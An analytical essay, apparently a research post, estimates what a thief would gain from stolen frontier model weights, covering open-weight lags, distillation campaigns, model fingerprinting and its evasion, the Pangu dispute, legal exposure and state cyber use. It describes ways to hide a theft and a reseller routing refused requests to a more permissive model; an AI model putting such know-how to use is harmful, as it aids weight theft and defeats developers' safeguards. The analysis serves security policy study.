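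Z.ai had launched the next open-weight model, GLM-5.3, by mid-August and released its weights after two weeks of safety evaluation (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in September that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. If Anthropic meant Mythos Preview, that model's lead over open-weight models had lasted about four months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so at 4 bits per parameter it would fit on two H200s, compared with the 16 that a thief would want for the example model.

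### The lag in general ability

Epoch AI also measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones with an index that combines scores from many tests across many subjects. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which no closed model was clearly better. The average lag was four months. This method is generous to open-weight models, because it counts one as having caught up if statistical uncertainty leaves it at least a 5 per cent chance of being better. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

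A rough check gives a slightly longer lag. The best closed models scored 8 points higher on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been advancing by 14 points a year, so the gap equals about seven months of progress. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, also differ by 8 points.

The choice of tests affects the estimated lag at least as much as the statistics do. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models may work harder at raising their scores on public tests. It also notes that leading companies don't always release their best models, which would make the true lag longer.

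| Estimate | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

A thief with their own task should probably expect results closer to those of the private tests, since no developer has tuned a model for that task. Seven months is a reasonable middle estimate, and four and ten months are plausible extremes.

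A lag in months does not measure how much better a stolen model is than one the thief could have had without stealing. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, matching GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older. But Fable 5 already scored 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*), so a thief who stole it would have had a model that scored nine points higher than GLM-5.2.

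### Distillation through the developer's own interface

Chinese laboratories can also distil closed models by collecting their answers in bulk. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories get access through resellers and false accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

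| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories with high confidence from network addresses and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Besides collecting answers, DeepSeek had Claude grade work against a set of criteria, which produces scores that a laboratory can use in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

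American officials made similar accusations in April and July, and three security agencies gave details in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware of this. They allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5's output to train Kimi K3, and they call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. Ruberry reports that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September.

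Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the release dates in Epoch AI's data. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train its V3 and R1 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in late September, long after the first versions of V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions, such as V3.2 from December 2025, but then the period they give would be wrong. They also list gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, among the models Moonshot distilled. These problems don't discredit the main accusation, which Anthropic's evidence supports for three of the firms, but they are a reason not to rely on the details.

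China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese firms. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* shows that in July the ministry had also denied that Chinese companies distilled American models, while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

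DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately comment on the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Moonshot employee Randy Xian had answered the July accusation by joking that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) quotes the reply and reports that several AI experts also found the accusation unjustified, partly because nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

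Xian's timing rules out the version of the accusation in which the model was trained from scratch, because nobody could train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that way in 15 days. But in that time a laboratory could post-train a model on another model's answers, especially if it could redirect its requests as fast as MiniMax did. Fable 5 had also been available for a few days in June, before Anthropic suspended access.

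### What distillation implies about the firms' abilities

If the accusations are broadly right, these firms are very good at using this kind of material. The 13 million answers are useful only to a laboratory that knows which abilities its own model lacks, can filter out bad answers and can train on the rest without damaging the model. The firms also turned the results into products that people choose over American ones for some work. A laboratory that can do this could almost certainly run a stolen model of conventional design, fine-tune it and learn from its output.

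No one outside these firms has compared one of their models with a version trained without distillation, so outsiders don't know how much of the firms' success came from it. The amount of material doesn't settle the question either. If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the text that Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. But DeepSeek taught two Llama models to reason at length with only 800,000 examples, so a small amount of well-chosen output can change a model a great deal.

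The firms' low use of computing is also ambiguous. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing used for GPT-5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later and scored nearly as high, 148 to GPT-5's 150. At the rate of algorithmic progress RAND reported, six months would reduce the computing needed by less than half. Distillation could account for the rest of the difference, but so could better research at Moonshot or tuning the model to public tests.

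The evidence also does not show that these firms would steal weights. Breaking a company's terms of use is much less serious than breaking into its servers. The commerce ministry defends distillation as normal practice, but it would find theft harder to defend. A laboratory that can distil a model has less reason to risk stealing its weights, at least while access to the model is for sale.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that Chinese companies "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". The front-end coding tests suggest that this is too strong for particular tasks. It is more plausible for general ability, because outsiders can't collect answers from a model until its developer lets people use it. A thief could take the weights before then, which makes an unreleased model a much more attractive target than a released one.

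### Two thefts compared

Suppose a thief copies two models on 1 January. One has been on sale for two months, and the developer will release the other in April. The thief takes two months to get each one working, and an open-weight model matches each one seven months after the developer releases it.

| Date | Model already on sale | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November | Developer releases it | |
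| 1 January | Thief copies it | Thief copies it |
| 1 March | Thief has it working | Thief has it working |
| 1 April | | Developer releases it |
| 1 June | Open-weight model matches it | |
| 1 November | | Open-weight model matches it |

The first stolen model puts the thief three months ahead of open-weight models, and the second puts the thief eight months ahead. The three-month lead helps only a thief who can't use the developer's own service for the task. Throughout March, the thief can use the second model, which no outsider can buy.

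The result depends heavily on both the lag and the time the thief needs to get the model working. The next table shows how many months of lead remain after that.

| Stolen model | Lag of open-weight models | Working in two weeks | Working in two months | Working in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On sale for two months | 4 months | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| On sale for two months | 7 months | 4.5 | 3 | 0 |
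| On sale for two months | 10 months | 7.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Three months before release | 4 months | 6.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Three months before release | 7 months | 9.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Three months before release | 10 months | 12.5 | 11 | 7 |

The gain also shrinks during those months, because open-weight models keep improving. If they improve steadily, the stolen model's advantage falls in a straight line to zero, and the total over the whole period is the area of a triangle:

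total gain = ½ × monthly improvement of open-weight models × (months of lead)²

Suppose open-weight models improve as fast as the frontier, by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. When the thief gets the stolen model working, it is 3.5 points ahead of them if it was already on sale and 9.3 points ahead if it was unreleased. The unreleased model's lead lasts less than three times as long, but the total gain is about seven times as large, because the gain depends on both the size of the lead and how long it lasts. Delays therefore matter too: a thief who gets the model already on sale working in two weeks has a lead of 4.5 months instead of 3, and more than twice the total gain.

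Actual progress comes in jumps, so a single open-weight release can erase most of the gain in a day, or the gain can stay the same for several months. Index points are also a crude measure of usefulness.

A more serious uncertainty is whether rivals start catching up only when the developer releases the model. That is a fair assumption if they depend on distillation, in which case a developer that holds a model back also prolongs the thief's lead. If they depend mostly on their own research, they make progress before the release.

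Mythos Preview is the nearest thing to a test of how long stolen weights would keep a thief ahead of open-weight models, because Anthropic withheld it from general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and puts it about seven months ahead of the trend in writing working exploits, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. Adding the usual lag of open-weight models would give a lead of more than a year. But GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, arrived about four months after Mythos Preview, and Anthropic itself described it as a rival. Anthropic's comparison may cover different skills, and the company has an interest in drawing attention to the dangers of open-weight models. Still, a thief who stole Mythos Preview expecting a year's lead would probably have had a shorter one.

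Banerjee makes a similar argument in *Why Steal Model Weights?*. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, a thief would gain little from the weights of a released model, but an unreleased one could be worth a lot if it speeds up AI research. Banerjee gives the example of a future model that makes research five times faster, a benefit that would outlast the stolen model's own lead.

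### Whether stolen weights are outdated before anyone can use them

If open-weight models lag by seven months, a thief would have five months to set up the model already on sale, or ten months to set up the unreleased one, before an open-weight model caught up. Skilled teams need far less time for a conventional design. Sivesind reports that outsiders were testing GLM-5.2 within days of its release. LMSYS had Kimi K2 running on 128 chips in about ten days. These teams had the developers' documentation, which a thief might lack, and an unfamiliar design could take months to set up. The claim that stolen weights are outdated on arrival is therefore wrong for a capable laboratory that steals a recent model, but often right for a thief with little skill at running models, or for anyone who steals a model that has been on sale for half a year.

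The claim is more accurate if "outdated" means worse than the developer's newest model. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April, about one every ten weeks. A thief who stole one of these on release day and took two months to get it working would have had the developer's best public model for about two weeks. Falling behind the newest model matters a great deal to a firm competing with the developer for customers, but much less to an organisation that can't use the developer's service and would otherwise be running an open-weight model.

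In hacking, the value of a stolen model depends on what defenders have as well as what other attackers have. AISI describes the lag between the best closed models and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A theft soon after release removes most of that time, and a theft before release may let the thief attack before defenders have the model. The stolen model becomes less useful as defenders fix more of the flaws it can find, even if it is still better than every open-weight model.

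Users can remain exposed for a while after developers fix a security flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had taken security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker no longer needed a stolen model to do this.

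## Why a rival firm would struggle to use stolen weights openly

A large AI company is better prepared than almost any other thief to use a stolen model during the few months that the model stays ahead of its competitors. Alibaba or Moonshot would already have the chips, engineers who run models of similar size, and customers who pay to use them. But anyone can inspect a public product. The original developer can buy access like any other customer, and if it recognises its own model, it can sue or go to the police.

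### How a developer could recognise its own model

A resemblance between two models is weak evidence of theft, because one model may pick up another's phrasing by training on answers collected through its public interface, a practice called distillation. To prove theft, the developer needs evidence that distillation would be unlikely to produce.

One option, suggested by Banerjee, is to train the model in advance to react to a secret passphrase, which the developer could later type into a suspicious product. In an example from *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), the passphrase is a long string of nonsense in several scripts, and the reply is "Time Changes Everything". False positives are unlikely because an unrelated model would almost never give that reply. This training need not harm the model much. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), a Llama 2 model with 13 billion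 parameters scored 52.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before this training and 51.3 after it. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose slightly.

Missed thefts are a bigger problem. Yoon, Chun and colleagues argue in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) that planted fingerprints often don't survive extensive further training, which a rival firm might well do anyway to suit the model to its products. The thief may also be an insider who knows about the passphrase. A firm could therefore still be guilty even if its model does not respond to the passphrase.

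The other option is to compare the weights themselves. Yoon and colleagues use four arrays in each layer (query, key, value and output) that control attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens. They measure how widely the numbers in each array are spread, and how that spread changes from the first layer to the last:

spread in a layer = standard deviation of all the numbers in that layer's array

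normalised spread = (spread in the layer − average spread) ÷ standard deviation of the spreads

similarity of two models = correlation between their normalised spreads, layer by layer

A similarity of 1 means the two curves have identical shapes. Yoon and colleagues checked the method on four models of documented origin and found close matches for all of them. Three were fine-tuned versions of Llama or Qwen models, and the fourth was a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had built from a smaller ordinary model. The paper gives no false-positive rate, so readers can't tell from it how often the method would wrongly implicate a firm.

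*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) presents a method that looks for direct correspondences between the weights of two models and calculates a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match so closely by chance. A p-value would be much more useful in court than a similarity score. But even a tiny one would show only that the models are related, and the firm might have licensed the weights or downloaded them legally.

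Comparing weights requires both firms' files. If the suspect keeps its model on its own servers, the victim needs a court order to get the weights. If the suspect publishes them, outsiders still lack the victim's. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) reported that its analysts had no way to tell whether DeepSeek had used stolen weights. They thought it unlikely because they saw no indirect signs of a theft, but added that probably only the victim would notice a theft.

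### The Pangu dispute

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI posted Yoon and colleagues' paper online. The paper alleged that Huawei had made the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by copying parts of it to serve as the experts. Alibaba had already published Qwen's weights, so the paper wasn't accusing Huawei of stealing them from a server. The allegation was still serious because Huawei presented Pangu as proof that its own Ascend chips could train a large model from scratch.

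| Models and arrays compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, query | 0.867 |
| Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, key | 0.928 |
| Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, value | 0.939 |
| Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, output | 0.973 |
| Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, average | 0.927 |
| Most pairs among the twelve models tested | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Pairs within the Qwen family | 0.4 to 0.9 |

Yoon and colleagues also found a similar match in the network's feed-forward arrays, although two of Alibaba's own models differed substantially there. Huawei's published code also contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost.

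Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the next day, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. That is a plausible explanation for the copyright notice, since developers often reuse each other's code and keep the notices, but it doesn't explain the correlation.

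The method has weaknesses that might explain the result. If it detected only common ancestry, unrelated models would score near zero, but most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The spread evidently changes in a similar way from layer to layer in many models, whoever trained them. Some pairs in the Qwen family reached about 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues consider within the natural variation among models that share training infrastructure and methods. A firm that followed Alibaba's published methods closely could conceivably get a high score without copying any weights.

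The sample is also small, with twelve models making 66 pairs. Even if the other 65 pairs were all unrelated and statistically independent, and none reached 0.927, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 4.5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The pairs are not independent, because each model appears in eleven of them, so the uncertainty is greater.

The argument is also partly circular. Huawei said it had trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, and Yoon and colleagues cite the match with Qwen as evidence that their fingerprint survives that much training. That follows only if Pangu came from Qwen, which is what the fingerprint is meant to prove. The three fine-tuned models they checked had much less additional training, so they can't show that the fingerprint survives training on Pangu's scale.

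According to zhangxinyue, the paper's unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The Decoder reports that someone later deleted the analysis from GitHub. Both are reasons for caution, but the two models are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The correlation is high enough to make copying a reasonable suspicion. Settling whether it happened would take a test with a measured error rate, or Huawei's training records.

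This uncertainty would offer little protection to a thief who planned to release a stolen model. Huawei was publicly accused within four days, and Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 also became public. A company that sold access without publishing the weights would avoid this kind of scrutiny, but a customer with a passphrase could still test the model.

### Whether selling access would pay

Banerjee argues that a thief could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model. The argument below includes steps that Banerjee leaves unstated.

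1. The thief would be selling the same product as the developer, so it would have to compete on price.
2. Serving a model costs less per token for an operator with more chips and more customers.
3. The thief has fewer of both. Banerjee's example is Russia competing with OpenAI.
4. The developer can therefore undercut the thief and still cover its costs.

The first premise fails wherever the developer doesn't sell its model. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so a Chinese firm selling a stolen copy there would compete with Kimi and DeepSeek rather than with Anthropic. The third premise is true of Russia but not necessarily of a large cloud company. The fourth leaves out the developer's need to recover its research and training costs, which the thief avoided.

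The earlier working estimate was that 10,000 H200s running the example model produce about 430 billion tokens a day for $720,000. At RAND's price of $5 per million, those tokens would sell for about $2.2 million, leaving a daily profit of $1.4 million, or roughly $130 million over a three-month lead. This assumes that customers keep the chips busy all day and that the developer doesn't respond. If the price fell to $1.70, the profit would disappear, and a developer with newer chips could probably afford to charge that. The firm would also have to subtract from its profit whatever it could have earned by serving an open-weight model on the same chips. Banerjee's conclusion is sound for Russia, but a Chinese cloud company with cheap computing might well make money.

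Banerjee allows an exception for a model that is not yet on sale and outperforms everything else at its price. Even then, Banerjee expects the developer to release its own best model and win on scale, but wonders whether corporate bureaucracy might slow it down. Caution could delay it much longer. A developer that withholds a model because it considers the model too powerful, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, might not want to sell it to everyone just to undercut a thief.

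With the eight-month lead from the earlier example, the same chips would earn about $340 million at $5 per million tokens, and a thief with no direct competitor could charge more. But the most profitable stolen models to sell would also be among the easiest to trace, because a firm that suddenly offered a model far ahead of its previous work would attract attention, and the developer would know which unreleased model to compare it with.

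### Using the model in private

A firm can avoid public tests by letting only its own staff use the stolen model. They could use it to generate training data for a new model that the firm sells as its own. Comparing the two models' weights should reveal no link, and a planted passphrase would probably not carry over to the new model, although hidden traits sometimes do. If the stolen model is already on sale, this approach has a modest advantage over distilling it through the developer's interface. The advantage is larger if the developer has not released the model or hides its full reasoning.

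A rival firm would probably gain more by using the stolen model to speed up its own research. Suppose a laboratory has 500 researchers, and each researcher's AI agents write 20 million tokens a day, working from the long prompts typical of agents. Running the example model for all of them would take about 550 H200s and cost $39,000 a day, or $78 per researcher. If the model were on sale, the laboratory could get the same help by paying for it, but the model's owner could then see what the laboratory was working on. Theft would be the only way to get an unreleased model that made research several times faster.

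Studying a competitor's weights is the least promising use, because weights reveal little about how the developer trained the model. Banerjee makes an exception for a model trained on the developer's internal documents, since a thief could ask the model about them. A reader replied that current models do not reveal their training methods and doubted that those methods were in the training data. The reader seems right about models on public sale, since developers have good reason to keep company secrets out of them. This is less certain for a model trained for the developer's own researchers.

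Even if a firm used stolen weights only internally, some of its employees would know. Engineers would have to install the model, and researchers would soon notice that it was better than anything their company had built. Any of them might later join a competitor or talk to investigators. US law also makes it a crime to receive or possess a trade secret knowing it was stolen, so a firm can break the law without selling anything.

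### What American prosecutors could prove against Linwei Ding

The conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows what American prosecutors can prove about stolen AI technology, though Ding took documents rather than weights. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, between May 2022 and April 2023 Ding uploaded to a personal account more than 2,000 confidential pages about Google's AI chips, network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. During those months Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. Ding told potential investors that copying and modifying Google's technology would be enough to build an AI supercomputer.

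In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Espionage carries up to 15 years per count, compared with 10 for theft, but prosecutors must prove more. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the act would benefit a foreign government or one of its instrumentalities or agents. *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of such proof and upheld the theft counts.

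Prosecutors did have evidence that Ding was interested in helping the Chinese state. In late 2023 Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. But the uploads had ended that April, and Chhabria called it "too great a leap" to infer Ding's intent that spring from contacts with state bodies in November, according to Courthouse News. Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer in December, after those contacts. However, Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* reports that Chhabria told prosecutors they had never argued to the jury that the download was itself a theft.

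Computer records can prove that someone copied a file, but it is much harder to prove whom the copying was meant to benefit. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. If a Chinese firm used stolen weights for its own profit, theft charges against its executives would therefore be more likely to hold up than espionage charges. Prosecutors would still have to show that the executives knew where the file came from.

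Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison and, according to Law360, described his theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

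The US government can also punish companies without a trial. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's start-up, on MiraclePlus, an incubator that had invested seed money in it, and on three entities linked to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The government first used this sanctions law in February, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Investors in a firm that uses stolen weights therefore risk losing access to American capital too.

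### Exposure in the United States, Europe and China

An American firm has the most to lose. Its executives live where American prosecutors can have them arrested, and a court in a civil case can order the firm to hand over its weights, training records and internal messages. A European firm faces similar civil risks. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 allows courts to stop a company from using a secret that it knew, or should have known, someone had obtained unlawfully, and to ban products that benefit significantly from that secret. The directive leaves criminal penalties to each country, but a European firm with American customers or offices could also face a case in the United States.

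A Chinese firm that sells only at home is much safer from American courts. Chinese law also forbids trade-secret theft, but an American developer could hardly count on official help. China's commerce ministry responded to the October sanctions by saying the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets, and threatened unspecified countermeasures.

American prosecutors can convict even a very large Chinese company. On 24 November 2026, a jury in Brooklyn found Huawei guilty on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets, bank fraud and breaking sanctions on Iran (Davis, 2026, *Chinese Tech giant Huawei convicted of stealing trade secrets*). Prosecutors alleged, among other things, that Huawei had sold routers containing code copied from the American company Cisco (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*).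 The jury rejected the charge that Huawei was a criminal enterprise. The company plans to appeal, but could have to pay billions of dollars (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*). That would be far more than the $130 million that the imaginary seller of a stolen model earned in three months, though Huawei's penalties would also cover crimes such as bank fraud and breaking sanctions.

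Other cases are less encouraging for a developer. In 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case accusing a group of Chinese steel companies of stealing DuPont's method of making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. It did so a few days into the trial, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. Huawei's case has been in the news since 2018, but the court will not sentence the company until September 2027, and Huawei has kept growing in the meantime. If a stolen model were only a few months ahead of its competitors, the firm that stole it would have finished using it years before a verdict.

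Sanctions and licensing decisions can come much sooner. A Chinese company that wants Nvidia H200 chips needs the US government's permission, and a credible accusation of theft could be enough for officials to refuse. A large cloud company might lose more from sanctions or a refused licence than it could earn by selling the stolen model, while a start-up with no foreign sales and only domestic chips would have little to lose.

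## What a well-resourced state laboratory would gain

A state laboratory can use a stolen model in secret and doesn't have to earn money from it, so it avoids most of the problems a rival firm would face. Suppose such a laboratory has 100,000 H200s and several hundred people who have already trained and served large models. Among the countries under American export controls, probably only China could gather that many chips, since Beijing's approvals could bring in four times as many.

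The laboratory already has most of what it would need to use stolen weights. Its chips could hold more than 6,000 copies of the 2-trillion-parameter example model, at 16 chips each. Its engineers would probably need only weeks to get a conventional design running well, and they could train it further. But open-weight models, or American models reached through resellers, may already meet the laboratory's needs. It would gain most from an unreleased model, or from using any frontier model for work that the developer would refuse or report.

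### Intelligence and cyber operations

State-linked hackers already go to some trouble to use American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, used Claude at every stage of its attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rewrote any that had been detected. The group stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including more than 300,000 identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

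Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates in Hunan province, targeted about fifty organisations. They also had Claude search network equipment around the clock for unknown security flaws, and it found more than a dozen possible ones in one month. Anthropic calls this espionage and says the material the group collected matched state priorities, but doesn't name a government client. An operator with links to Iran used Claude to compile public information into handbooks for targeting American warships.

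These cases are good evidence that states want frontier models, but weaker evidence of how much stealing them would help. The hackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models. None of the attacks depended on a technique new to defenders. The report also covers only what Anthropic noticed, so it leaves out groups that hid better or used other models.

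With stolen weights, the hackers would no longer lose their accounts in the middle of an operation, and no foreign company would see their targets. An open-weight model on the state's own machines would give the same privacy, so this is no reason to prefer a stolen one. States do have reason to want that privacy. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been passing some of their customers' requests to Claude without the customers' knowledge. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person and thought Kimi was doing the work. Another was working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry, and exposed working passwords for a government database.

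A stolen model would be useful mainly because it is more capable than open-weight models. In AISI's tests, a version of Mythos often took over a simulated network on which the open-weight GLM-5.2 usually stalled. An intelligence service that copied such a model before its release could attack networks that were too difficult for its other models. Any flaws it found before open-weight models caught up would remain useful until defenders fixed them.

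Chips would hardly limit this work. If the laboratory attacked 1,000 networks ten times each and used 100 million tokens per attempt, the most that AISI allowed, it would use a trillion tokens. If most of those were input, as is usual for AI agents, 1,000 H200s could process them in about two days. The same chips could process a million intercepted documents of 10,000 tokens each in about half an hour, although a free model could do most of that reading nearly as well. The service would run short of people before it ran short of chips. In the operations Anthropic describes, humans still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and a service with access to hundreds of new networks would need officers who can decide how to use that access.

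### Military and industrial use

Chinese military researchers already use the output of American models to train their own. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) summarises a review by Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patent applications. The review found that several institutions linked to the military had trained models for defence systems this way. Distillation suits weapons because it can produce models small enough for modest hardware, and a drone can't carry the two servers that the example model needs.

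A stolen frontier model would therefore be more useful for designing weapons than for running inside them. In one case from Anthropic's report, a researcher linked to China's Academy of Military Sciences used Claude to build about 16 software modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. Partway through the software's 12 versions, the researcher changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher also ran another model on an internal network and connected the software to it. A stolen model could have both written the software and run on the internal network, with no risk of a ban. Still, the researcher finished all 12 versions with a model that anyone outside the restricted countries could buy, so a stolen model would have added more convenience than ability.

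Scientists whose work the developer restricts might gain more. In one 30-day period, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, most of them ordinary civilian science. But its safeguards limited one researcher who studied dangerous viruses to its weakest models, and a reseller that served such researchers built a system that used a more permissive model for requests Claude would refuse. A frontier model with its refusals removed would be better than anything these researchers could otherwise use, and they would need very few chips to run it.

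A stolen model keeps its lead for months, while weapons programmes usually take years. Code and designs produced in those months remain useful, but if an army took two years to approve the model, free models would have overtaken it long before then. The armed forces would also have to change how they work, as Michael Horowitz has argued about aircraft carriers.

The laboratory would have too few chips to supply the stolen model to the whole economy. Its chips could serve about 1.8 million office workers, a small part of the workforce in a country of China's size. With that many users, the theft would also soon become known. The state could instead distil the stolen model into products that its companies sell openly, but those companies already distil American models in bulk. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone.

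### The theft in *AI 2027*

A stolen model could be worth much more if it sped up the thief's own AI research, because the benefit would carry over to every later model. Alibaba evidently sees some value in using a model this way, since Anthropic found the company using Claude to develop its training environments and research new model designs.

The best-known account of such a theft is fictional. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a race between OpenBrain, an invented American company, and DeepCent, an invented Chinese one that comes to lead a national AI project. In mid-2026, Chinese leaders believe they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once. They can take the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk OpenBrain improving its security first. They wait, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027.

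| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| Early to mid 2026 | Agent-1 makes progress in algorithms 50% faster | About six months behind |
| February 2027 | Agent-2 makes it three times as fast | Steals Agent-2; has half as much computing power as OpenBrain |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 makes it four times as fast | Works on running Agent-2 efficiently, which takes about a month |
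| August 2027 | AI makes research 25 times as fast | AI makes research 10 times as fast; two months behind |

The theft helps DeepCent cut its lag from six months to two. OpenBrain replaces Agent-2 with a better model about a month later, but DeepCent keeps benefiting because it continues to train the stolen model. By August, however, the lag has begun to grow again. DeepCent is advancing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips, and at that rate it would need four months to cover the ground OpenBrain covered in the previous two.

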